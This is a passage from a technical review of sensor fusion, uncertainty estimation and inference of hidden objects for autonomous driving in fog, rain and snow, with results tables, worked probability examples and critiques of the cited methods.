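Neural networks that combine sensors usually learn the weights rather than calculate them from variances. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave an early example for bad weather in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They combined a camera, a lidar, a radar and a gated camera, which sends out infrared flashes and records only the light returning from a chosen range of distances. Bad weather is rare even in 10,000 kilometres of northern European driving, so they trained the network only on clear scenes and used the rest for testing.

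The network weights each sensor's features by the entropy of its data. The program turns each sensor's data into an image, with zeros where readings are missing, and computes the entropy of each 16-by-16-pixel patch. It uses the same formula as U4D, but replaces the class probabilities with the share of pixels that have each value, so a blank patch has an entropy of 0. The network converts the entropy into factors between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor's features by them. During training, Bijelic and colleagues randomly blanked sensors and set their entropy to 0, so the network learned to ignore patches without information.

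These are the average precision scores for cars at moderate difficulty:

| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Camera alone | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| All sensors, combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, features exchanged throughout | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| The same, with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

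In dense fog, simple fusion scored almost 10 points lower than the camera alone. The network had learned from clear-weather data, in which lidar and camera agree, but in fog they disagreed. Only the version that used entropy scored higher than the camera alone.

Entropy seems to do more than detect fog, because it added 5.3 points in clear weather and 4.2 in dense fog. Scores can't be compared across weather types, since the foggy scenes contained simpler traffic. The detector draws its boxes in the camera image, which favours the camera and doesn't test whether the distance is right.

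Entropy measures variety regardless of its cause, so a lidar patch full of scattered snow returns has high entropy even though the returns are false. This network's training data also contained no real snow.

### Making two uncertainties comparable

Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, start by estimating the uncertainty of the detected objects. A camera detector and a lidar detector each propose boxes, and each runs ten times with Monte Carlo dropout to measure how much its boxes and class probabilities vary.

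The inverse-variance rule cannot directly combine the camera's and lidar's box uncertainties, because the camera's boxes are measured in pixels and the lidar's in metres, and the two uncertainties change differently in fog. For false detections in dense fog, the camera's uncertainty about the box rose sharply while the lidar's fell slightly.

Lou and colleagues therefore compare each box with correct detections from the same sensor. If correct detections have a mean class uncertainty μ and a standard deviation s, a box with uncertainty u gets the factor

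μ / (μ + max(0, u − μ − s))

With μ = 0.3 and s = 0.1, a box with an uncertainty of 0.35 gets a factor of 1, and a box with an uncertainty of 0.7 gets a factor of 0.5. A similar factor penalises low class probabilities. A small expert network for each sensor processes these values, and a gating network combines the results into new confidence scores for the boxes. The module is called UMoE.

UMoE was added to two pairs of detectors trained on clear scenes from the dataset that Bijelic and colleagues recorded. In dense fog, average precision in 3D rose from 31.9 to 35.5 for the first pair and from 27.8 to 37.2 for the second. In snow, it rose from 41.1 to 44.3 for one pair and barely changed for the other. The dense-fog test has only 88 scenes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Ten repeated training runs suggest that the first pair's gain is unlikely to be due to chance in training, but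 all ten used the same scenes.

Feeding the uncertainty scores straight into the fusion network, without the expert and gating networks, gave 35.4 in dense fog, almost the full gain. Uncertainty therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in fog, a stronger result than in ModalPatch, where it added about one point. However, the ten runs slow the camera detector from 40 frames a second to 6.

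### When one good sensor beats two

Like the fog results above, *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026), a summary of several years of research, describes how fusing a corrupted sensor can be worse than using one good sensor alone. Mohan's remedy loses 1.2 percentage points when a sensor fails, compared with about 5 for a baseline called IAL.

*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) deals with camera failure in 3D panoptic segmentation, which assigns every lidar point to a class and, for things like cars, to an individual object. The network learns how unreliable an image is by comparing the features of a clean image with those of an artificially damaged copy. If d is the predicted difference at some location, the network multiplies the camera features there by exp(−d) and adds the result to the lidar features. A d of 0.1 scales the camera features to 90% of their original size,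 and a d of 2 scales them to 14%. Unlike ModalPatch's weights, these depend on the absolute level of d, so a completely blank image loses most of its influence everywhere.

The scores below are panoptic quality, from 0 to 100, on nuScenes. Mohan and colleagues trained all the fusion methods with simulated camera failures.

| Method | Trained on lidar only | Lidar and camera | Camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
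| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

The losses of 1.2 and about 5 points are relative to each method's lidar-only version. Compared with having both sensors, UP-Fuse loses 7 points and IAL 7.7, and when the camera fails UP-Fuse leads IAL by only 1.3. UP-Fuse avoids most of the harm from a failed camera, but no weighting can recover the information the camera supplied.

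With both sensors working, training on damaged images without the uncertainty weights lowered the score from 79.6 to 78.9, and adding the weights raised it to 80.7. The predicted difference d correlated with the real difference at 0.73 for fog and 0.96 for missing images, which are easier because they are blank.

The design weights the camera features before adding them to the lidar features, but the lidar features always keep their full weight. It therefore cannot reduce the influence of a bad lidar scan, such as one taken in fog.

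A detector can gain some robustness without estimating how reliable each sensor is. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, trained a detector on a shuffled mixture of lidar-only, camera-only and combined data. When both sensors deliver data, the detector averages their features. Without the camera, it scored 64.5 mAP, compared with 56.4 for the standard BEVFusion. Without the lidar, it scored 20.0, compared with 1.1, and with both sensors 67.4, compared with 66.9. Of the four ways of combining features that they tried, averaging was also the most robust overall to simulated corruptions, though the differences were small.

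Averaging still gives a bad sensor half the weight. At the worst level of what the paper calls "camera fog", this detector scored 35.7 on the nuScenes detection score, a broader measure than mAP, compared with 69.6 with no camera at all. If the fog affected only the images, switching the camera off would have almost doubled the score. Training on missing sensors prepares a network for an empty input, but not for a foggy image that it still processes as input.

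### Radar as a map of free space

Simply adding radar, the obvious substitute for lidar in fog, may improve a detector less than expected. When Panwar and colleagues added an undisturbed simulated radar to a detector that used camera and lidar data, its score improved at every fog density, but least in dense fog. Their radar covered only the area in front of the car, where 43% of the objects were, and did not record echo strength.

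Radar can also produce an occupancy map, which gives the probability that each patch of ground contains something. Weston, Cen and colleagues (2018), in *Probably Unknown*, trained a network to turn a radar scan into a map of 600 by 600 cells, each 30 centimetres wide. The training labels came from two lidars on the same car:

- A cell with a lidar return counts as occupied.
- Cells between the car and the first return in that direction count as free.
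- Cells behind the last return count as unobserved.
- Cells between the first and last returns, or in a direction without any return, have no effect on the training.

The last rule means that a missing lidar return never teaches the network that a space is empty.

For each cell the network predicts a score μ and a standard deviation γ, and the probability that the cell is occupied is approximately

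sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πγ²/8))

where sigmoid converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. A score of 2 gives 88% if γ is 0 but only 68% if γ is 4, so uncertainty pulls the answer towards 50%. For unobserved cells, the training pushes μ towards 0 and γ towards 1, which amounts to "unknown".

In Weston and colleagues' tests on city streets, the overlap between predicted and true occupied cells was 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the better of two versions of the standard radar filter. For free cells, the scores were nearly equal (0.91 and 0.92). An overlap of 0.35 is still too low for a planner to rely on the map alone. The map's uncertainty mainly marks space hidden behind objects. The team did not test whether it also rises in heavy rain, when drops near the radar add false echoes.

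*Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (2020) describes a related approach that splits the belief about each cell between "free", "occupied" and "unknown", with noise in the data increasing the share for "unknown". A planner can then distinguish a cell with conflicting evidence from one with no evidence, whereas a single probability could be 50% in both cases.

### Lidar-like points from radar

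Most detectors are designed for dense point clouds, but radar produces sparse ones. Several groups therefore train diffusion models on paired radar and lidar scans to generate the scan that a lidar would have recorded. *Towards Dense and Accurate Radar Perception Via Efficient Cross-Modal Diffusion Model* (2024) predicts the lidar's view from above and compresses the many diffusion steps into a faster model. Later methods produce full 3D points. *R2LDM* (2025) makes the radar point cloud up to ten times denser, and *Diffusion-Based mmWave Radar Point Cloud Enhancement Driven by Range Images* (2025) works on range images to reuse models trained on photographs. *RaLD* (2025) starts from the raw radar spectrum, which is noisier than the finished point cloud but contains more information. The review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026) calls this kind of radar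 enhancement "moderately mature".

A radar beam is too wide to measure the outline of a distant car, so the model adds the outline based on what cars usually look like in the clear-weather lidar scans it learned from. It draws a car where the radar detected something. This may help a detector find the car, but the sharp edges of the generated points are a poor measure of how precisely the car's position is known.

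Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HyperDet*, limit which points their model can add to data from 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. On one truck dataset, fewer than 2% of 4D radar returns came from labelled objects, compared with about 10% of lidar returns. The model generates points only to fill out objects and leaves the measured background unchanged. It predicts the scene from above, from the front and from the side, and keeps a point only if it appears in all three views and is close to a real radar return. The method improved radar-only detection on two datasets.

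The check against real returns should remove objects that appear only in the model's output, but it does not remove ghost targets, because those produce real returns.

Each generated point also copies the speed and echo strength of the nearest measured return. If one return has 20 generated points around it, the detector receives 21 points with the same speed from a single measurement. Averaging the 21 speeds as if they were independent would understate the standard deviation by a factor of 4.6. A detector trained on such point clouds can learn to give the copied values less weight, at least in conditions similar to its training data.

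### Repairing lidar features with radar

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (Li, Geng and colleagues, July 2026) introduces DCDA, a method that uses radar data to repair lidar data and then fuses the two. DCDA adds noise to the lidar features and removes it in three steps, guided by the radar features. Starting from the damaged features rather than pure noise preserves the scene information that remains in them.

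The method needs no pairs of damaged and clean scans. Instead, DCDA is trained with two other networks, both fixed beforehand. It learns to repair features so that a detector trained only in normal weather can still find the labelled objects, and so that a second network, trained to distinguish normal-weather features from others, classifies the repaired features as normal.

DCDA was trained on real drives from K-Radar, a dataset with lidar and 4D radar. The training drives were in normal weather, rain and sleet, and the tests covered all seven of the dataset's weather types. The table compares DCDA with L4DR, an earlier lidar and radar detector, by average precision for cars. The "From above" scores ignore errors in height.

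| Weather | In training | From above: L4DR | From above: DCDA | In 3D: L4DR | In 3D: DCDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | 68.3 | 68.4 | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| Rain | yes | 68.2 | 67.2 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| Sleet | yes | 56.0 | 64.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| Overcast | no | 80.4 | 81.8 | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| Fog | no | 81.3 | 88.8 | 36.7 | 41.9 |
| Light snow | no | 74.8 | 77.1 | 29.6 | 35.1 |
| Heavy snow | no | 31.7 | 35.9 | 21.9 | 26.3 |

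DCDA did better in every type of weather except rain. Heavy snow was still by far the hardest condition, and even with the repair the detector located few cars accurately in 3D. The biggest gain in 3D was under overcast skies, which hardly affect a lidar, so some of the improvement must come from something other than repairing weather damage. Both methods scored higher in bird's-eye view in fog than in normal weather, presumably because the foggy drives had easier traffic.

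Comparing the same detector with and without DCDA is a fairer test of the repair. In the four weather types missing from the training data, DCDA raised the average bird's-eye-view score from 66.0 to 72.7. Processing time rose from 30 to 71 milliseconds per frame, which is still fast enough for ten scans a second. In the heaviest simulated snow, DCDA scored slightly below L4DR (32.8 against 34.2 in bird's-eye view). Li, Geng and colleagues explain that such snow leaves little structure for the method to recover.

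DCDA uses the same radar data twice, first to repair the lidar features and then in the fusion. If a crash barrier produces a ghost target in the radar data, the repair could add a trace of it to the lidar features, and the two sensors would seem to agree. The paper does not test for this, and average precision might not reveal it, because that score depends on how a detector ranks its boxes. A detector that overstates every probability without changing the ranking gets the same score. Finding the problem would require measuring the detector's calibration separately on scenes where the radar had filled in much of the lidar data.

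### Help from other lidars

Lidars on other vehicles or at the roadside provide new measurements from different viewpoints, and combining these measurements is called cooperative perception. However, fog or snow usually affects all the lidars at once, so their failures are not independent.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, found that a cooperative detector can miss a vehicle even when all of the points on it survive. In one scene, the detector missed a vehicle although simulated fog left its 1,042 original points in place. The fog also added 25 points within the vehicle's outline, so this example alone does not show why the detector missed it.

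To separate the causes, they took simulated clear scans and replaced only the points on vehicles, or only the points around them, with points from a foggy or snowy version of the same scan. The detector had correctly found 22,642 vehicles in the clear scans, counting a vehicle once for each scan in which it was found.

| Points changed | Missed in fog | Missed in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the vehicles | 9,703 (43%) | 4,739 (21%) |
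| Only around the vehicles | 5,774 (26%) | 10,092 (45%) |

In snow, changes to the surroundings did more harm than changes to the vehicles. This is because the detector computes features for each cell of the scene, and later layers mix the features of neighbouring cells. The features at a car's position therefore also depend on the road and walls around it.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this with real scans from roadside lidars. When they deleted points around the vehicles in directions where bad weather usually thins out the returns, the detector lost 72 of the 326 vehicles it had found. When they deleted the same number of surrounding points at random, it lost only 10 to 18. They then restored the original features around the labelled objects, just before the program combined the two lidars' data, and the detector found 71 of the 72 vehicles again. Restoring equally large areas elsewhere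 recovered none.

A car on the road has no original features to restore, so the practical repair works on the detector's boxes instead. Detectors produce thousands of candidate boxes and discard most of them. The repair adds copies shifted by up to half a metre in each horizontal direction, then ranks all the boxes again using the points that each lidar measured nearby. On a heavy-snow recording excluded from training, average precision for cars rose by 3.71 points, from 23.4 to 27.1.

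On the recordings used for development, the score rose from 25.7 to 29.9, and re-ranking the original boxes accounted for all but 0.65 points of the gain. Deleting suspected snow with the DSOR filter lowered the score from 25.7 to 9.8. The repair recovered only six to eight of the 72 vehicles lost in the deletion experiment, because the detector had produced no accurate box for 41 of them. The repair also roughly doubled the processing time, to 0.58 seconds.

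Cooperative detection can also score lower than a single lidar, even after the repair. On a rainy recording from another dataset, the repair raised a different cooperative detector's score from 32.9 to 37.9, but the receiving lidar alone scored 45.0.

These results matter for imputation because many methods concentrate on objects. A program could restore every lost point on a car, and the detector might still miss the car if the road around it remained empty or full of snow. Counting the points that survive on each object is useful but does not predict detection by itself. A better test would restore only the objects, then only the surroundings, then both, and run the same detector each time. Filling in the surroundings is risky because, as described earlier, a generated stretch of road can cover a real obstacle. Training the detector on scans with damaged surroundings might avoid that risk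 because it requires no invented points.

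## Inferring unseen objects with scene graphs

Most of the methods described so far start from a sensor reading of the missing object, such as an earlier scan, a radar echo or a few surviving lidar points. A pedestrian who was already standing in dense fog when the car arrived may have produced none of these. The remaining evidence is indirect, for instance a car ahead that brakes for no visible reason.

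A point cloud contains only positions, so it can't store such evidence, but a scene graph can. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano et al., 2026) defines a scene graph as a set of nodes and edges tied to places in a 3D map. The nodes are objects or areas, such as a car, a crossing or a lane, with attributes like type and size. The edges are relations between them, such as "next to" or "part of". If the graph contains "car A is in lane 2" and "car A is braking", software that has learned what drivers brake for can add a possible obstacle to lane 2. This is object-level imputation, which infers an object that may or may not exist, whereas point-level imputation estimates the distance a beam should have measured.

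### A braking car as evidence

Suppose fog hides the road in front of a lead car, and the chance of an obstacle there is 5%. The lead driver brakes with a probability of 0.8 if there is an obstacle and 0.1 if there is not. All three numbers are invented. When the driver brakes, Bayes' rule gives

P(obstacle | braking) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04/0.135

or about 30%. In 1,000 such situations the driver would brake 135 times, 40 of them for an obstacle. If the driver does not brake, the chance drops to about 1%. If a second driver also brakes, independently of the first and with the same probabilities, it rises to 77%.

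A planner needs the percentage because the best response depends on it. Say that hitting the obstacle costs 100 at full speed, 20 after slowing down and 1 after braking hard. Slowing down itself costs 1 for the delay, and hard braking costs 10 because the car behind may not stop in time. These are the expected costs:

| Chance of an obstacle | Keep speed | Slow down | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
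| 1% | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 10.1 |
| 30% | 30 | 7 | 10.3 |
| 77% | 77 | 16.4 | 10.8 |

When the chance of an obstacle is 30%, slowing down is the best choice. A program that reports only obstacles with a chance above 50% would leave this one out, and the planner would keep its speed. With a cut-off of 20%, the planner would treat the obstacle as certain and brake hard, unnecessarily in seven cases out of ten. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposes passing such probabilities through to a planner that limits the risk of collision, but reports no experiments.

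Fog also changes the probabilities, because drivers who cannot see far brake more often without an obstacle and may not see a real one in time. If the probability of braking becomes 0.5 with an obstacle and 0.4 without one, braking raises the chance of an obstacle only from 5% to 6%, and not braking lowers it only to 4%. A program that still used the clear-weather probabilities would estimate 1% when the driver does not brake, and underestimating the chance of an obstacle is more dangerous than overestimating it.

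### A belief about each object

To store the 30% probability, a scene graph needs a node for an object that may not exist. Rotondi and colleagues note that most systems keep a single estimate of the world. According to *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026), there is still no general framework for uncertain relations in scene graphs of changing environments.

Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Scene Graphs*, solve part of the problem. Instead of one graph, they define a probability distribution over all the graphs that could explain the measurements Z:

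P(S, θ | Z) = π(S | Z) · B(θ | S, Z)

S stands for the objects, their types and their relations, and θ for their positions and extents. In principle, the first factor could hold the 30%. Their program, called HGG, builds and updates the graph in four steps:

1. **Create.** It groups labelled points into objects and describes each object as a Gaussian, with a mean μ for its position and a covariance Σ for its extent and orientation. It also stores the number of points, κ. Together these define a belief about the true μ and Σ (a Normal-Inverse-Wishart distribution), in which the position has a variance of Σ/κ.
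2. **Match.** It compares new objects with stored ones of the same type, using the distance √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + D), where D grows with the difference between their covariances. It also compares the types of their neighbours, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. A second pass aligns the parts of the matched objects.
3. **Merge.** It averages the positions of matched objects, weighted by their numbers of points.
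4. **Correct.** As data arrive, it adjusts the sensor's recent path together with the objects' positions and extents, giving more weight to observations with more points. It also refines each object's shape, and corrects the whole path when the sensor returns to a known place.

For example, if 400 points place an object at 20 metres and a new observation with 25 points places it at 21 metres, the merged position is 20.06 metres, whereas a plain average would give 20.5.

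The matching step accounts for uncertainty less than it appears to. Σ describes how large an object is rather than how uncertain that size is, and the count κ affects only the merging and the correction. The count can also make the belief too narrow, because each point is counted as separate evidence. For example, a lidar behind a car may collect 400 points on the car's rear, which is about 1.8 metres wide. The formula then gives an uncertainty of 3 centimetres for the car's sideways position. The lengthwise uncertainty is even smaller, although the car's centre is about 2 metres ahead of those points.

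Ali and colleagues tested HGG on six datasets and gave F1 scores for five of them. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real objects found with the share of reported objects that are real.

| Data | HGG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| uHumans2, three simulated indoor scenes | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Two recordings of their own, one partly outdoors | 0.88 and 0.94 | 0.42 and 0.60 |
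| KITTI, real drives | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| KITTI-Carla, simulated drives | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| MCD, two university campuses | 0.80 and 0.82 | 0.54 and 0.56 |

On the sixth dataset, ScanNet-SG, the task was to match objects between separate indoor scans. HGG scored 0.57 without training for the task, against 0.59 for the best trained method. Outdoors, the program takes 13 to 26 milliseconds per scan. Its average position error on KITTI was 1.26 metres, which fell to 0.21 metres when it was given the car's true path, so most of the error came from the estimated path.

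When Ali and colleagues removed the belief and merged objects by plain averaging, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.74 on one of the campuses and from 0.88 to 0.63 on their partly outdoor recording. This is strong evidence that modeling uncertainty improves a map of objects the sensors have detected.

Ali and colleagues report no tests in fog, rain or snow, however, and HGG doesn't infer objects that no sensor has observed. It represents only the second factor, the geometry, as a belief. It treats each object's existence, type and match with earlier observations as certain, and they leave uncertainty about these for future work. An object without returns therefore gets no node, so the graph can't represent the 30%.

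### Graphs with nodes for missing objects

Some indoor robots already use scene graphs that include unseen objects. *Belief Scene Graphs* (2024) describes "blind nodes", which represent objects that are likely to be in a room but have not yet been found. A follow-up, *Estimating Commonsense Scene Composition on Belief Scene Graphs* (2025), estimates where in the room those objects would be. Both methods rely on rooms having fairly regular contents, and roads are less predictable.

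The closest equivalent for driving is *Knowledge-based Entity Prediction for Improved Machine Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth, 2022). In its example, a ball bounces across a residential street. A knowledge graph, which links scenes, objects and general concepts, records that a ball is a toy, that children play with toys and that children live on such streets. A program can therefore predict a child before any sensor detects one. It represents each node and relation in the graph as numbers and predicts which links are missing.

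Wickramarachchi and colleagues tested three ways of computing these numbers on scenes from PandaSet, a driving dataset. The best one predicted the types of missing objects with 89% accuracy, while the other two reached only 23% and 18%. The test does not show how much information from the scene improved the predictions, because it has no baseline that just guesses common types. Guessing "car" would often be right on a city street. The program also predicts only an object's type, not its position, so a planner could not use the prediction to determine which lane the child might enter. Wickramarachchi and colleagues list bad weather among the causes of missed objects but don't test it.

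*KLDrive* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a knowledge graph from imperfect detections. Three detectors, one each for cameras, lidar and the two combined, propose objects, and the program merges proposals that agree. If an object appears in the frames before and after a gap, the program linearly interpolates its missing position. An energy function then scores sets of candidates, penalising duplicates, weak evidence and implausible motion, and the program keeps the set with the lowest energy. A large language model answers questions about the scene by searching the graph.

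KLDrive answered 65.0% of the questions in NuScenes-QA correctly, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method. With perfect information about the objects, it answered 84.5% correctly, so the detection errors that remained after the repair lowered its accuracy by almost 20 points.

KLDrive labels each candidate as observed or filled in, the kind of label described as missing in earlier sections. But it gives a filled-in object the average confidence of the observations just before and after the gap, however long the gap is. Tian and colleagues designed the method for offline analysis, and it needs the frame after the gap, which a moving car does not have yet. It also cannot recover an object that every detector missed in every frame.

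### Other drivers as sensors

The braking example needs to know how drivers behave with and without an obstacle. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, learned this from data. They divide the area in front of another driver into cells, and for each cell m and observed action a they compute

p(m | a) = p(a | m) · p(m) / p(a)

which is the same rule as in the braking example.

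Five people drove for about an hour each in a simulator, at 10 to 15 miles an hour. In half of the 1,440 trials, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The program sorted the driving into ten typical actions by distance to the crossing and by speed and acceleration over the last half second. It then learned from a fifth of the data how often each action occurred with a pedestrian in each cell. A following car could observe the driver's action but not the pedestrian.

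Afolabi and colleagues scored each map by its difference from the true one, with 0 for a perfect match. Using the driver's actions reduced the average difference from 1.09 to 0.17. The task was easier in the simulator than in real traffic, because a pedestrian appeared in every second trial. With that 50% prior, the braking probabilities from the example above would give an 89% chance of an obstacle instead of 30%.

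They also used 346 real video clips of drivers and pedestrians. The task was to infer where the pedestrian stood, given that there was one. Without any information about the driver, the true position scored 0.064 (a higher score means a better guess).

| Driver's action | Score of the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
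| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car helped the program infer what was there, but its inferences from a fast-moving car were badly wrong. Afolabi and colleagues point out that the clips contain few examples of driving at constant speed. Still, a driver who has not noticed a pedestrian also keeps moving, and the program would then almost rule out the pedestrian's actual location.

*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to several drivers and several explanations of each driver's behavior. A car moving at constant speed may be on an open road or in flowing traffic, so the network turns one second of driving into a set of possible maps, each with a probability. The program combines the maps from all visible drivers. If the maps from two drivers each give a 69% chance that a cell is occupied, the combined chance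 is 82%. That is correct if the drivers react independently, but too high if the second driver brakes only because the first did.

The data came from overhead recordings of one real junction without traffic lights. Itkina and colleagues calculated what each car could not see and scored the hidden cells:

| Method | Accuracy, occupied cells | Accuracy, free cells | Accuracy, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
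| *People as Sensors*, extended to several drivers | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Itkina and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The newer method has better overall accuracy but misses a third of the occupied cells, twice as many as the older one. The first column matters most for avoiding collisions. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, judging from the numbers, only 1 or 2% of the cells were occupied, so a program that labeled every cell free would score about 98%. The newer method runs 56 times a second, which is fast enough for a car, but no planner used its maps in the test. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) added a planner for navigating through crowds.

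Newer methods predict hidden road users and their paths together. SceneInformer, from 2024, places points 1.5 metres apart in the hidden areas and estimates for each point whether a road user is there and where it would go. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) tested SceneInformer on recorded traffic from Waymo and found that fewer than 2% of the points it marked as occupied were correct. Many of the wrong points lie around a real car, so there are fewer false cars than this figure suggests.

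The training explains part of the problem. It gives occupied points 50 times the weight of free ones, so that the network does not ignore them. With this weight, a point whose true chance of being occupied is p gets an ideal output of

50p / (50p + 1 − p)

so a true chance of 2% appears as about 50%. A planner that took the output for a probability would brake constantly. In theory, the formula can be reversed to recover p, but only if the network has learned the weighted probabilities accurately.

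Rothenhäusler and colleagues' method, MatchInformer, assigns each real road user to a single prediction during training, which removes most of the duplicates. When other road users blocked the most space, it scored 0.28, compared with 0.18 for SceneInformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A prediction within 2 metres counted as correct. In one of their two detailed examples, both methods missed a car that had never been visible. Both methods did better with cars that had been visible earlier, which is a much easier task.

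### Tests with a planner

Almost all of this evidence comes from recordings or simulators, in which the inferred object could not change what the car did. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) comes closer to a driving test. The system keeps a hypothesis for a road user that has disappeared behind another vehicle, and its planner uses that hypothesis. In one recorded scene, an earlier system called SparseDrive stopped tracking the hidden road user and planned a path across that road user's future route, while BeyondSight left more room. The hidden road user had been visible before, so the example doesn't show that a car can avoid someone it has never detected.

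| Method | What it adds | Tested on | Used by a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Nothing unseen | Recordings, simulations and a walking robot | By the robot, in three tasks |
| Wickramarachchi and colleagues | Types of missing objects | Recorded drives | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Objects seen before and after a gap | Recorded drives | No |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Hidden pedestrians | Simulator and video clips | No |
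| Itkina and colleagues | Hidden traffic | Recordings of one junction | No |
| Rothenhäusler and colleagues | Hidden road users and their paths | Recorded traffic | No |
| Papais | Road users seen earlier | Recorded drives | Yes, for planned paths |

A driving system could use a scene graph to infer an obstacle in fog that its sensors never detected, attach a reliable probability to it and slow down accordingly, but this is still a proposal. The components exist separately, and the methods that infer hidden road users from other drivers' behavior have not been tested in fog.

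### Assuming the worst

The cautious alternative needs no learned prior. It assumes that every hidden area contains a road user behaving as dangerously as possible, and allows only plans that would still avoid a collision. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give the example of an infinitely long vehicle that emerges at maximum speed. Set-based versions calculate everywhere a hidden road user could reach within the next few seconds and keep the car out of those areas. Researchers are still developing the approach, for instance in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026).

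The rule is easy to apply to a stationary obstacle in fog. If the lidar reaches 25 metres, the car has to be able to stop within 25 metres, which limits it to about 52 kilometres an hour on the wet road from the earlier example. This limit is the same however likely an obstacle is, and whether or not it resembles anything in the training data. It therefore also covers rare cases, such as a mattress or a child on the road, which a learned model is most likely to get wrong.

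Moving road users make the rule much stricter. Suppose the car needs four seconds to cross a junction, and cross traffic may travel at 60 kilometres an hour. A hidden vehicle could cover 67 metres in that time, so the car can go only if it sees 67 metres of empty road. If a parked van blocks the view, the car can creep forward until it sees past the van. If fog limits the lidar to 25 metres, creeping forward doesn't help, and the car has to wait for the fog to clear unless it has a sensor that reaches further. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that such caution can cause deadlocks in dense traffic, and that a car that behaves unpredictably can be a danger. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) also criticises set-based methods for overestimating risk, but notes that learned methods struggle to predict the paths of hidden road users.

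Worst-case methods also rely on assumptions. A vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road could hit even a stationary car, so no plan is safe against every possible road user. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour, for example by assuming that others stay below a maximum speed or keep to their lanes. These assumptions are at least explicit, so an outsider can check them much more easily than relations stored in a neural network.

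The two approaches can work together if inference from other drivers is only allowed to make the car more cautious. A braking lead car would then make the car slow down further, but a lead car that keeps going would never justify driving faster than the worst-case rule allows. A wrong inference would delay the car and perhaps make it brake unnecessarily. However, inference could no longer end a deadlock, which Itkina and colleagues want their method to do. When a driver who blocks the view begins to turn left, their method infers that the road ahead of that driver is free and that the waiting car may be able to go too. The turning driver can usually see the oncoming traffic in clear weather, but may also be guessing in fog.

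## Whether the stated uncertainty holds in bad weather

A planner that slows the car for a 30% chance of an obstacle depends on that figure being right. If obstacles turn up in 60% of such cases, the car is going too fast. Researchers can't check a single estimate, because an obstacle is either there or not, so they compare many stated probabilities with how often obstacles were present.

### How to score an uncertainty

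One common score is the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to the true value. For a Gaussian estimate, this is the formula ModalPatch uses in training. Large errors with small stated uncertainties dominate the average score. Suppose a network fills two cells of a range image with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 metres for both, and is off by 0.5 metres in the first and 3 metres in the second. The scores are 0.7 and 18.2, where lower is better. If the stated standard deviation for the second cell had been 3 metres, its score would have been 2.5.

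The expected calibration error is easier to interpret. It groups predictions into bins by their stated confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by bin size. For example, a detector might report 60 boxes at 90% confidence, of which 48 are real, and 40 boxes at 50%, of which 20 are real. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is 6 points.

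For distances, the usual check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The miscalibration area averages the gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%, so 0 is perfect and 50% is the worst possible value.

These measures are all averages, and fog is rare, so they can look correct even when the stated uncertainty is wrong in fog. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 intervals should each contain the true distance with 90% probability, with 950 from clear weather and 50 from fog. If 880 of the clear-weather intervals and 20 of the fog intervals contain the true distance, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage in fog is 40%.

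Calibration scores for detectors also leave out objects the detector misses. A pedestrian with no predicted box adds nothing to the calibration error, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in fog and still have a perfect score.

### Clear-weather confidence in fog and snow

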